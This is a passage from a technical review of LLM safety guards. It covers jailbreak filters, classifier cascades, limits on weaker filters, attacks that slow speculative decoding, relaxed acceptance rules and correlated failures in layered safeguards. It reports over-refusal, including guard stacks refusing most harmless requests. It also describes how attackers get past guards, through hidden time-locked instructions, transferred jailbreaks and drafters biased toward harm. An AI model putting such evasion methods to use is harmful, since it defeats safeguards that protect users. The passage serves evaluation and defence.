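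With a 125-million-parameter draft model, the system had on average 57% fewer misses than the input guard on prompts from the attack tool GCG, but only 7.74% fewer on prompts from another tool, AutoDAN. GCG prompts transferred to small models at rates of up to 0.88 when the small model wrote one response. For AutoDAN, the highest rate was 0.53 and most were below 0.2. The drafts add little when an attack works specifically on the large model, and an adversary who knew about the defence would aim for such an attack. Cai and colleagues argue that differences in vocabulary make this hard to do.

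They also compared the system with Llama Guard 2 reading the prompt and the large model's complete response. The drafts reduced misses by 17.38% on average, with a standard deviation of 44.65%. A spread that wide means the drafts did worse in at least one combination of attack and model. The measure also favours the drafts, because it counts a miss whenever a guard passes an attack prompt, even if the large model refused it. A guard that correctly passes such a refusal would be marked as having failed.

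Checking took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 seconds for the input guard alone. For AutoDAN attacks on Llama 3, detection took less than 1 second, compared with 101.6 seconds for a guard that waited for the whole response. However, a guard that checks text during generation could have stopped much earlier.

All the Llama Guard versions wrongly rejected about 2% of harmless prompts, which were everyday writing and reasoning tasks. That rate is high for a large service, and it would probably be higher for harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

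### The theoretical limits of a weaker filter

Input guards usually use much less computation than the models they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this difference can make reliable filtering impossible. Their proof hides an instruction in a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic message that is quick to write but takes a set amount of computation to open. They construct a language model that opens the message and follows the instruction. A filter that runs significantly faster than the model cannot open the message or distinguish it from an ordinary prompt, so it must either block many innocent prompts or let harmful ones through.

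The theorem rests on realistic assumptions: standard cryptography and a varied supply of innocent prompts. Its main limitation is that it proves only that such a model exists, not that any particular commercial model behaves this way. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may seem contrived, but point out that attackers have exploited weaknesses that at first looked artificial. The theorem also gives no failure rate, so an operator cannot use it to estimate whether a given guard will miss one attack in ten or one in a million.

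The assumption that the filter is faster fits most input guards, but not a guard as large as the base model. Two further theorems also cover slower filters, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker through a secret or public key. Such cooperation would be implausible in a model the operator trained, but less so in one from an untrusted supplier.

Filtering the output does not fully solve the problem. Ball and colleagues prove that harmful and safe outputs can be indistinguishable even to a filter that runs for longer than the model. The proof assumes a standard of harm that the filter cannot compute. They note that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. Harm is harder to recognise in a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers than in plain instructions for a known weapon.

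All these results concern filters outside the model. A classifier that reads the base model's internal activations can use computation the base model has already done, so the theorems do not rule out such a classifier. Whether it works has to be tested experimentally.

### From separate classifiers to exchange classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements of guards in commercial use. Its first guard used one classifier for the prompt and another for the response, both trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that these classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), they increased computation by 23.7% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations. That increase is only 19 conversations,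 so the estimate is imprecise.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes failures of this design. Some harmful exchanges looked harmless when each classifier saw only one side. Disguising text impaired the base model. Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. But the loss varied so much that the researchers expect attackers to find disguises that impair the model less.

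They therefore switched to an exchange classifier, which checks the response in batches of tokens during generation and can see the prompt. This was more robust but used 50% more compute than the two separate classifiers. A two-stage design, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier, uses less compute. Because the small classifier doesn't refuse anything, its threshold can be low without annoying users.

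In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the base model's activations. By the paper's estimate, a probe needs about 20,000 times less computation per token than a separate model with 4 billion parameters. Like SEAT, the system averages its scores over recent tokens. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the final score was 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the larger classifier's. The combination worked well partly because the probe and the larger classifier made less similar errors than two external classifiers did.

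| Design | Computation, relative to separate classifiers | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two external classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined score | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

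The fall in computing overhead is large and easy to verify. Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at about 1% of the model's own computation. The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the table lists the earlier design's rate as 0.073%, which would make the drop 32%. The final system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate designs. The 0.05% comes from a month-long trial on live traffic in which the classifiers ran in the background, and it counts every flagged query, harmful or not.

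The evidence on robustness is encouraging but rests on few discovered vulnerabilities. At the rate vulnerabilities were found in the separate classifiers, 198,000 queries would reveal 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The designs also protected different base models. A vulnerability counted as high-risk only if it let an attacker get answers to more than five of eight target questions, in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, so the table would omit an attack that extracted a single dangerous answer. Paid testers found no attack that got answers to all eight questions from the system with two external classifiers, but experts outside the paid programme did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

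In the staged design, an exchange that the probe does not escalate never reaches the second stage. If the probe escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the second stage catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. A tester with access to the scores should record which stage missed each attack, because retraining the larger second-stage classifier cannot fix a miss by the probe.

### Who receives the false alarms

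An overall refusal rate of 0.05% can still mean frequent refusals in one subject, because false alarms are not spread evenly. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, although they had set all of them to the same refusal rate on general conversations. If biology made up 0.5% of a service's traffic and received all the refusals, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean refusing one biology request in ten.

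Anthropic accepted a much higher rate of false positives when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It blocked almost all biology queries, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic, and sent them to a less capable model. When it later redeployed Fable 5, Anthropic said that a new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined its classifiers against new threats. Average refusal rates from the previous winter would not have predicted these changes well.

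Sending a blocked request to a weaker model makes a false alarm less disruptive, but a block then does not always end in a refusal, so testers have to judge the weaker model's answer too. Some interventions may be invisible to the user. Anthropic told Fortune that it would make Fable 5's safeguards on AI development visible, after criticism of its original choice. Testers who cannot see an intervention may mistake a weaker answer for the best answer the base model can give, so they need a record of every switch between models.

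For two of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, OpenAI added activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer on a sensitive subject while it is being generated. OpenAI also scans certain conversations in real time. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol occasionally included potentially hazardous biological information in its answers when it ran without the API-level safeguards. The best systems on SecureBio's test refuse over 90% of high-risk prompts, with safeguards both in the model and around it. An operator who obtains a model without the surrounding classifiers cannot rely on test results for the complete service.

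### When attackers can copy the context

Even a guard model that read text perfectly would still raise some false alarms. A virologist and an attacker may need the same answer, and the attacker can imitate the virologist's wording, stated purpose and conversation history. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs*, from July 2026, argues that in such cases a system cannot provide useful capability, reliable safety and open access all at once.

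If two people present identical evidence, the safeguard must answer both with the same probability. A developer who wants to answer 90% of virologists must therefore also answer 90% of the attackers who copy them. Changing the threshold changes both rates equally, and a more capable guard doesn't help because the two groups present the same evidence.

The paper proposes adding a trusted credential that is hard to copy and that predicts how a person will use the answer. If 95% of legitimate users and 5% of attackers can obtain one, a system that answers only credential holders would serve those same shares of each group. The share of attackers served depends on how well the issuer checks applicants and how many credentials attackers steal.

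The argument depends on the same answer being useful to both groups. If a request has almost no legitimate use, a developer can refuse everyone and affect few legitimate users. The argument is also weaker if the system can give a partial answer. OpenAI trained its GPT-5 models to do this with "safe completions", which aim to be as helpful as safety policy allows instead of only complying or refusing. A general explanation may satisfy a student without helping an attacker much, but it will not satisfy a professional who needs the details.

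The other main assumption is that copying is easy. Anyone can copy a stated profession, but a long account history or a verified identity takes more effort. Anthropic says it is refining the safeguards on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 partly by considering "a range of account trust signals". A tester can measure how much protection such signals add by having a red team try to acquire them and recording the time and money it takes. If a new account with a plausible story gets the same answers as an established laboratory, attackers can copy the signals in practice and the argument applies in full.

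## Testing draft-and-verify systems for attacks on speed

In a draft-and-verify system, a large model checks blocks of tokens proposed by a small drafter. Under the exact acceptance rule, disagreement between the two affects only speed. An adversary can therefore slow the system down but cannot use the drafter to make it less safe. Some systems relax the rule to gain speed, which allows disagreement to change the text as well.

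### How the exact rule preserves the output

The exact rule comes from Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*. The drafter draws a token from its own distribution, p_draft. The system then accepts the token with probability

min(1, p_large(token) ÷ p_draft(token))

If the system rejects a token, it discards the rest of the block and draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p_large − p_draft). The replacement is always a token that the drafter proposes less often than the large model would. If the system accepts the whole block, the large model's pass supplies one extra token.

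Suppose the drafter would usually comply with a harmful request and the large model would usually refuse.

| | Refuse | Comply |
|---|---|---|
| Drafter's probability | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Large model's probability | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Drafted and accepted | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Added by resampling | 0.60 | 0 |
| Final output | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The system always accepts a drafted refusal, but it accepts a drafted compliance only one time in seven. The remaining 0.60 of probability goes to resampling, which can only produce a refusal here. For any two models, accepted drafts give each token the smaller of its two probabilities, and resampling adds whatever is needed to reach the large model's probability.

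The guarantee therefore covers even a malicious drafter. In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, Kadadekar (2026) trained a drafter to prefer harmful responses and paired it with an ordinary 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On 4,006 samples, the output was byte-for-byte identical to the output with a normal drafter. Rounding errors do cause small departures from the theory. In a separate comparison with the large model running alone, 9.3% of 2,859 outputs differed, but only 10 of them changed category on a safety measure.

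The chance of accepting a drafted token is the sum, over all tokens, of the smaller of the two models' probabilities, which is 0.40 in the example. Unlike KL divergence, this overlap always lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the order of the models. Under greedy decoding, the system accepts a drafted token if it is the large model's most probable token.

### What disagreement costs

A drafted token is useful only if the system has accepted every token before it. With four drafted tokens and a constant acceptance chance a, the expected yield of one cycle is

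1 + a + a² + a³ + a⁴ = (1 − a⁵) ÷ (1 − a)

The 1 is the token that the large model always supplies. Leviathan and colleagues convert the yield into a speed by dividing it by the time a cycle takes. The next table assumes that the drafter needs 5% of the large model's time and computation per token, and that checking five positions takes no longer than computing one.

| Acceptance chance | Tokens per cycle | Speed, relative to ordinary decoding | Computation per token, relative to ordinary decoding |
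|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 2.80 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 2.3 | 1.92 | 2.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.93 | 4.7 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 5.2 |

An attack that lowers the acceptance chance from 0.8 to 0.3 makes a response of the same length take 2.4 times as long. But even constant rejection makes this system only 20% slower than it would be without a drafter. The last column matters more on a busy server, where the extra computation takes capacity from other users.

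### Three attacks on acceptance

Three studies from 2026 searched for short pieces of text that make the large model reject more drafts. In all three, finding the text required access to the large model's weights, but using it requires only sending it to the system.

In *Mistletoe* (May 2026), Sun, Dai and colleagues tried to lower the acceptance of drafted tokens while keeping the response apparently normal. They tested five drafting systems on Vicuna 7B and 13B, open models from 2023. On average, the speedup from drafting fell by about half on dialogue, coding and arithmetic, and the number of tokens per pass fell by 27% to 29%.

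Tokens per pass is a more reliable measure than speedup. Drafting cannot normally multiply speed by more than the number of tokens per pass, yet one system ran 3.39 times as fast as ordinary decoding with only 2.51 tokens per pass when it was not under attack. Under attack, its speedup fell by 57%, but its tokens per pass fell by only 8%. Something other than the rejection of drafted tokens must have affected the timings.

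The responses were also less normal than the paper's summary suggests. In a test of the attack's components, the output's perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is, rose from 2.5 to 49.2. It reached 334 without the parts of the method meant to preserve the output.

In July 2026, Wang, Zhou and colleagues reported a similar attack, which also needs access to the drafter, in *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding*. Their main system paired a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with a 0.5-billion-parameter drafter. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the attack raised the mean time per answer by 62.3%, from 26.05 to 42.29 seconds. They then tried the same attack text on other tasks. Multiplying time by speed estimates how much longer the responses became.

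| Task | Time per response | Tokens per second | Estimated response length | Quality before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | +62% | −36% | +4% | 82.1% and 80.2% correct |
| Coding (HumanEval) | +142% | −31% | +68% | 82.9% and 68.3% correct |
| News summaries | +30% | −19% | +6% | 0.204 and 0.043 (overlap with a reference summary) |

Rejected drafts accounted for nearly all the delay on arithmetic, but much of the delay on coding came from longer responses, which would slow any language model. On summaries, the attack ruined the output. A tester should therefore record tokens per second and response length as well as total time.

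The attack also reduced speed by 27% on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and by 77% on EAGLE-3, a drafter that uses the large model's internal activations. However, the paper's sample prompt places the attack text inside the model's turn, where ordinary users can write only if the interface lets them prefill the start of a response. In both examples of recovered answers, the response also starts oddly, once with a stray code fragment, before reaching the correct result.

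In *Speedbumps*, Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026) studied a more realistic attacker, who controls only content that an application inserts into its prompt, such as a news article. They tested seven drafting methods on Vicuna 13B. The stronger version of their attack reduced tokens per pass by 43% on summaries, 19% on arithmetic and 10% on coding. In the worst case, the large model needed 3.2 times as many passes per token. At temperature 1, some attacked systems ran slower than ordinary decoding, one at 0.90 times its speed.

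Summary quality fell by 48%, so these attacks were noticeable. When Jones and colleagues penalised changes to the output on arithmetic, most configurations recovered 70% to 93% of the lost accuracy but gave up 66% to 95% of the reduction in tokens per pass. The exception was a separate drafter that reads the prompt itself. The attack could mislead this drafter without disturbing the large model, and tokens per pass stayed 12% to 16% below normal.

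Jones and colleagues also tested the other two studies' objectives in their own set-up. Those objectives reduced tokens per pass by 4% and 8% on average, compared with 16% and 22% for the two versions Jones and colleagues designed. They did not reproduce the other studies' search methods or text placement, so the comparison doesn't refute the original results, but it does suggest that the size of the slowdown depends heavily on where the attacker can write.

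### What the attacks have not shown on commercial services

The three studies ran open models on the researchers' own hardware, and none attacked a commercial service. Commercial services do use draft-and-verify decoding. For example, Google reports using it in its search engine's AI Overviews, according to *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

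Outsiders do not have a closed model's weights, and attack text made for one model may not work on another. When Jones and colleagues moved text between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, their stronger attack kept only 12% to 43% of its effect. The attack transferred much better between drafters for the same large model, so an application built on a well-known open model is a more plausible target. Jones and colleagues suggest that the timing of streamed text might reveal which drafts a closed service accepts, which would let an attacker search without the weights, but they did not test this.

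The effect on other users is also unmeasured. Jones and colleagues processed one request at a time, while commercial servers process many together. Drafting saves less time on such servers, so an attack has less speedup to remove, but checking drafts that are then rejected could delay other people's requests. The operator would bear most of the cost, because a customer who pays per output token pays no more for rejected drafts unless the provider charges for them or the response becomes longer.

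### When acceptance is approximate

Leviathan and colleagues describe a relaxed rule that multiplies p_draft by a lenience factor between 0 and 1 before the comparison. In a translation test, a factor of 0.1 doubled the speedup from 2.5 to 5. That factor lets a token become up to ten times as likely as it would be under the large model, which is too loose a limit to protect a refusal. In the earlier example, a factor of 0.5 raises the chance of complying from 0.10 to 0.20, and a factor of 0.1 raises it to 0.70, the drafter's own rate.

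*When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) describes another relaxed rule, available in Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, software for running language models. The rule accepts a drafted token if the large model assigns it at least a set fraction of the probability of the model's first choice. Under greedy decoding, a system using this rule might comply with a request that the large model alone would always refuse.

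Zhang and colleagues measured the effect with six relaxed rules and two pairs of models. A score of 1 means the system performed as well as the large model, and 0 means it performed only as well as the drafter.

| Test | Qwen3, exact rule | Qwen3, relaxed rules | Llama 3, exact rule | Llama 3, relaxed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | 1.02 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Resisting instructions planted in the input | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
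| Coding | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Arithmetic | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

Relaxing the rule lowered scores by 0.22 to 0.24 on the two security tests and by 0.06 to 0.12 on the others. The exact rule should score 1 on every test, but some of its measured scores were off by almost 0.1, so the other measurements could be off by that much too. The security losses are much larger than that error. They also varied by rule, and one rule preserved 99% of Qwen3's resistance to jailbreaks while making coding 1.78 times as fast.

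Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the damage to the first few tokens, which is consistent with shallow safety alignment. Their defense checks early drafts more strictly and later ones more leniently. It cut attack success by up to 92.4% and kept 99.8% of the speedup of existing methods.

Kadadekar found no significant loss of safety under a looser acceptance setting at temperature zero. But in one run with a 70-billion-parameter model, the strict and loose settings produced identical safety rates, so the loose setting may have barely relaxed the acceptance rule. A tester has to confirm which rule the deployed software applies, because a setting's name may not reveal it.

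*Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026) found that relaxed acceptance makes responses longer, so a system can accept more drafts and still take longer to finish.

### When acceptance also depends on safety

*SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) adds a safety check to the acceptance decision. The drafter writes a whole step of reasoning at a time. The large model scores the step's quality, and a small classifier that reads the large model's activations scores its safety. If the step is safe but of poor quality, the large model rewrites it. If it seems unsafe, the system goes back, inserts a reminder to check for harm, has the drafter write 20 alternatives, and keeps the safest. Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding also lets the small model influence the text, whereas the guard that reads a small model's drafts discards them.

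| Qwen3-32B with a 1.7-billion-parameter drafter | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless XSTest requests refused | Speed on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drafter | 65% | 1% | 1.00 |
| Exact speculative decoding | 65% | 1% | 1.38 |
| Acceptance by quality alone | 67% | 8% | 2.14 |
| SafeSpec | 7% | 10% | 2.06 |

In the second row, exact drafting left safety unchanged, which agrees with the theory. SafeSpec was faster and much safer, but unlike exact drafting, it doesn't guarantee unchanged output. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 58% to 52%. The quality score measures only whether a step is correct and logical, so the system may accept a harmful step from the drafter if the safety classifier misses it.

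The classifier also raises many false alarms. When Xu and colleagues made the system refuse as soon as the classifier detected danger, it refused 73% of the harmless XSTest requests. Having the system write alternatives corrects most of these errors but takes time. On jailbreak prompts, the system ran at 0.87 times the speed of the undefended model. An adversary without access to any weights can therefore slow it by sending requests that merely look dangerous. Xu and colleagues compare this to a firewall that slows down while it blocks an attack. The comparison is reasonable if such requests are rare, but an operator should limit how many one user can send.

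### Watching the acceptance rate and falling back

Attacks on speed lower the acceptance rate, which the operator can record with little extra computation. Kadadekar used counters in vLLM, another program for running language models, to measure the rate for each request. Wang and colleagues propose comparing it with a baseline for the same type of prompt and returning to ordinary decoding if it drops sharply. Neither they nor Jones and colleagues tested this defence.

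Each task needs its own baseline. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the large model normally accepted 6.0 tokens per block on arithmetic and 2.5 on summaries. Under attack, the arithmetic figure fell to 3.7. An alarm that triggers below 3 tokens for all traffic would flag ordinary summaries and miss the attack on arithmetic.

A large drop in the acceptance rate is easy to detect with a suitable baseline. Suppose the chance of accepting a draft token is normally 0.8, an attack lowers it to 0.3, and the system raises an alarm when it rejects the first draft token in at least 10 of the first 20 cycles. If cycles are independent, the alarm catches 98% of these attacks after about 29 tokens and flags 0.3% of normal requests. Smaller drops take longer to detect, and some harmless requests, such as those in a rare language, may also have low acceptance rates.

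Other checks are weaker. A filter that looks for unnatural text in the prompt can miss a few odd words in a long document, and an attacker can search for more fluent wording. A check on the response misses the attack when the answer is still correct.

Falling back to ordinary decoding too early can slow the response further, which is what the attacker wants. In the cost table, drafting is still 1.19 times as fast as ordinary decoding at an acceptance chance of 0.3, and ordinary decoding becomes faster only below about 0.17. On a busy server, an operator may still prefer to fall back sooner, because drafting at 0.3 uses 3.6 times as much computation per token as ordinary decoding.

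The operator should turn drafting off only for the affected request, since turning it off for everyone would let one attacker slow the whole service. If all requests were equally long and 10% of them slowed from 2.80 to 1.00, total processing time would rise by 18%. An operator who accepts documents from strangers needs that much spare capacity, or a limit on how many such requests each user can send. Relaxing the acceptance rule would also raise the acceptance rate, but an attack meant to slow the system could then make it less safe.

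## Whether tests of the parts predict the whole

If a draft-and-verify system uses the exact acceptance rule, a tester can judge its safety by testing the large model alone, because the drafter cannot change what the system writes. This does not hold for systems with a guard model, a reward model or a reweighting guide. Their testers often have a separate score for each part and must decide how well those scores predict the behavior of the combined system.

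### The arithmetic of joint failure

Suppose a base model gives a harmful answer on 10% of attack attempts, and a guard misses 10% of the same attempts. The user receives harmful text only when both fail, so

system failure rate = model's failure rate × guard's miss rate on the attempts that beat the model

If 10% of attempts beat the model and the guard misses 10% of all attempts, the system fails on 1% of attempts when the two failures are independent. If the guard misses 60% of the attempts that beat the model, the system fails on 6%. The guard's overall miss rate is still 10% in that case if it misses only 4.4% of the other attempts.

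Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, express the same result through ρ, the correlation between the two failures:

joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here, p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates of the two parts on the same inputs. When both are 0.10, the square root is 0.09. The last column of the next table gives the number of independent layers, each failing 10% of the time, that would produce the same system failure rate. This measure comes from Yang (2026), *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*.

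| Correlation | Guard's miss rate when the model fails | System failure rate | Equivalent independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.0% | 2.0 |
| 0.20 | 28% | 2.8% | 1.6 |
| 0.56 | 60% | 6.0% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 100% | 10.0% | 1.0 |

When a guard can only block text, separate tests of the base model and the guard put limits on the system's failure rate, even if the correlation between their failures is unknown. The guard cannot create harmful text, so the system cannot fail more often than either part does on the same attempts. If the parts fail at rates p₁ and p₂, the system's failure rate is also at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, when that number is positive. The upper limit does not hold for reweighting guides, because two models that would each refuse a request can comply when a steering rule combines them.

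Failures can coincide even if the two parts have nothing in common, because some requests are hard for both. Suppose each part fails on 91% of the hardest tenth of requests and on 1% of the rest, or 10% overall. Even if the failures are independent within each group, the system fails on 8.3% of all requests. An adversary who sends only requests from the hardest tenth succeeds 83% of the time.

### Known attacks against known filters

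Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, provide the best evidence that component scores can be useful. They tested ten known attacks, seven models and six filters, using 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic. Five filters checked both the prompt and the response, and one checked only the prompt. The pass rate is the share of attack samples that a filter never flagged.

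The attacks succeeded between 6% and 97% of the time against GPT-4 Turbo without a filter. When used as the filter, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 let through no more than 6% of the samples from any attack. Five of the six filters caught every sample of the most successful attack. Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack, and that tests of models alone may have overstated the practical threat.

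The filters differed greatly in how many harmless requests they flagged. These rates come from the original requests, without any attack.

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 46% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 98% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |

PromptGuard flagged everything, so its high detection rates are not useful evidence, and any claim about "at least one filter" is trivially true if PromptGuard is included. The results for o3 support the conclusion better. If an operator blocked whatever any of the other five filters flagged, the system would refuse between 14% and 43% of the harmless test requests, depending on how much the false alarms overlapped. The rate would probably be lower on everyday requests, because the harmless test requests shared their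 topics with harmful ones.

The pass rate can overstate the system's failure rate, because it includes attempts that would have failed against the model anyway. On Mistral 7B, one attack succeeded 98% of the time and Llama Guard passed 8% of its samples, so by the limits above, the two together would fail on 6% to 8%. On Vicuna 7B, another attack succeeded 64% of the time and Llama Guard passed 26%, so the system's failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 26%.

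The prediction for Mistral is precise only because the model almost always failed. When both parts are fairly safe, separate scores give a much less precise estimate of the relative risk. If each part fails on 1% of attempts, the system might fail once in 10,000 attempts or once in 100.

Xin and colleagues also saw signs that the model and the filter tend to fail together. The two Llama models resisted most attacks, but the jailbreaks that succeeded tended to be harder for filters to detect. Multiplying the average rates would therefore make these systems look safer than they were. The overall pattern is more reliable than any single figure, because some of the study's figures cannot be right. For one attack on GPT-4o, PromptGuard caught 99% of the prompts, so at most 1% could have passed, but the reported pass rate is 29%.

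The study used existing attacks and did not design new ones against the filters. *STACK* (2025) reports that an attack designed for a whole pipeline of safeguards succeeded on 71% of a set of clearly harmful requests.

### How often two checkers miss the same thing

Yang directly measured coinciding failures among checks that approve or block an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database. The test set contained 560 actions that the checks should block. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

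| Pair of checks | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

When one of the two judges missed a dangerous action, the other missed it about half the time. By Yang's measure, the pair was equivalent to 1.3 independent layers. Choosing judges from different vendors helped little. Cross-vendor pairs with complete records of which model had answered were equivalent to 1.3 to 1.4 layers, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 for single-vendor pairs.

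A better score for one part may not improve the system. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. The rule set itself helped such panels more than a fourth judge did. Across the four possible panels of three, the rule set caught a total of 86 actions that the panels had missed, while the fourth judge caught 22.

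In these two comparisons, an action counts as missed if the check referred it to a human instead of blocking it. Counting referrals as misses raised one judge's miss rate from 1.4% to 9.8%. The higher figure is the relevant one for an operator without human reviewers.

The near-independence of rules and judges also calls for caution. The joint rate of 1.3% comes from seven actions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 2.6%, and Yang's formal tests did not establish independence. The rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in a field their developers had not covered, so a check can fail independently of other checks and still catch little. No adversary adapted to the checks, and one who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

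### Shared errors within and across model families

A guard and a base model from different companies may still make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

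Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. An operator who replaces a guard with a more capable one may therefore gain accuracy, but the new guard may share more errors with the model it checks, which would make the second check less useful.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, although that range comes from other research.

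None of these figures can replace a test of two guards. Kim and colleagues measured whether two models' wrong answers matched, but two guards that both miss a harmful text always give the same wrong answer, "safe", so the useful number is how often both miss it. Some questions also have a very plausible wrong answer, which makes unrelated models look alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by estimating the expected agreement from other models' answers to the same question. A tester could do the same for two guards by using several other guards to identify texts that are hard for all of them.

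Shared errors can also distort the test. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. If the judge in a safety test misses half of the harmful responses that get past the guard, a system that fails on 6% of attempts will appear to fail on 3%. The judge should therefore come from a different model family than the guard, and a human should check a sample of the responses that both accepted.

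### What happens when safeguards run together

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B: a guard model, two filters for unusual text, two classifiers that read the model's activations, a cautionary system prompt, and a method that alters the prompt several times and takes a vote among the responses. They attacked each safeguard separately with prompts tailored to it, then attacked the whole stack.

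For the six safeguards other than the guard model, the same requests tended to succeed whichever safeguard was in place, with pairwise correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. But two runs of the attack against the unprotected model were also correlated, at 0.62. Differences in request difficulty accounted for 71% of the average correlation between safeguards. The experiment therefore found no clear weakness specific to any pair, and it did not show that any pair was independent.

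Two safeguards' results can be highly correlated because neither safeguard does anything. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same 800 attack prompts through every safeguard, four of the seven almost always returned the unprotected model's response. Block rates can also mislead. On Llama 2 7B, one activation classifier blocked 514 of the 800 attack prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed without it. A tester can detect both problems by sending the same prompts to the unprotected model.

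The next table compares results for the assembled stacks with predictions from separate tests of their safeguards. Each prediction is the share of requests on which every safeguard in the stack failed when the researchers attacked it alone.

| Safeguards around Vicuna 7B | Predicted attack success | Measured attack success | Best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
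| The two text filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| The two activation classifiers | 67% | 75% | 73% |

Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that separate tests make a stack look safer than it is. The gap is real, but much of it could come from randomness in the attack rather than interactions between the safeguards. Each run against the unprotected model succeeded on about 74% of requests. With a correlation of 0.62, the formula predicts that two runs would both succeed on about 67%. This gap of 7 percentage points arises without any safeguard, and the four pairs they tested had gaps of 7 to 9 points. Requiring success in six separate runs would widen the gap further. A tester with only separate results can reduce this error by attacking each part several times and counting a request as unsafe if any run succeeds.

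Over-refusal provides clearer evidence of interaction because it involves no random search. When the researchers tested each safeguard separately, at least one led to a refusal on 60 of 100 harmless requests. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that the system had answered with each safeguard alone. The cautionary prompt and the voting method both change what the model writes, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. On a separate set of 400 harmless requests, the predicted rate was 90% and the measured rate was 99.5%.

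The stack's strength also depended heavily on the type of attack. The guard model let through 3% of attempts from one type and 19% from another, even though the second tried only a thirtieth as many candidate prompts. Every other safeguard looked stronger against the second type. An operator who ranks the components using only one attack could therefore rely on the wrong component. Both base models are small and date from 2023, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current commercial systems.

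### Parts that are harmless alone

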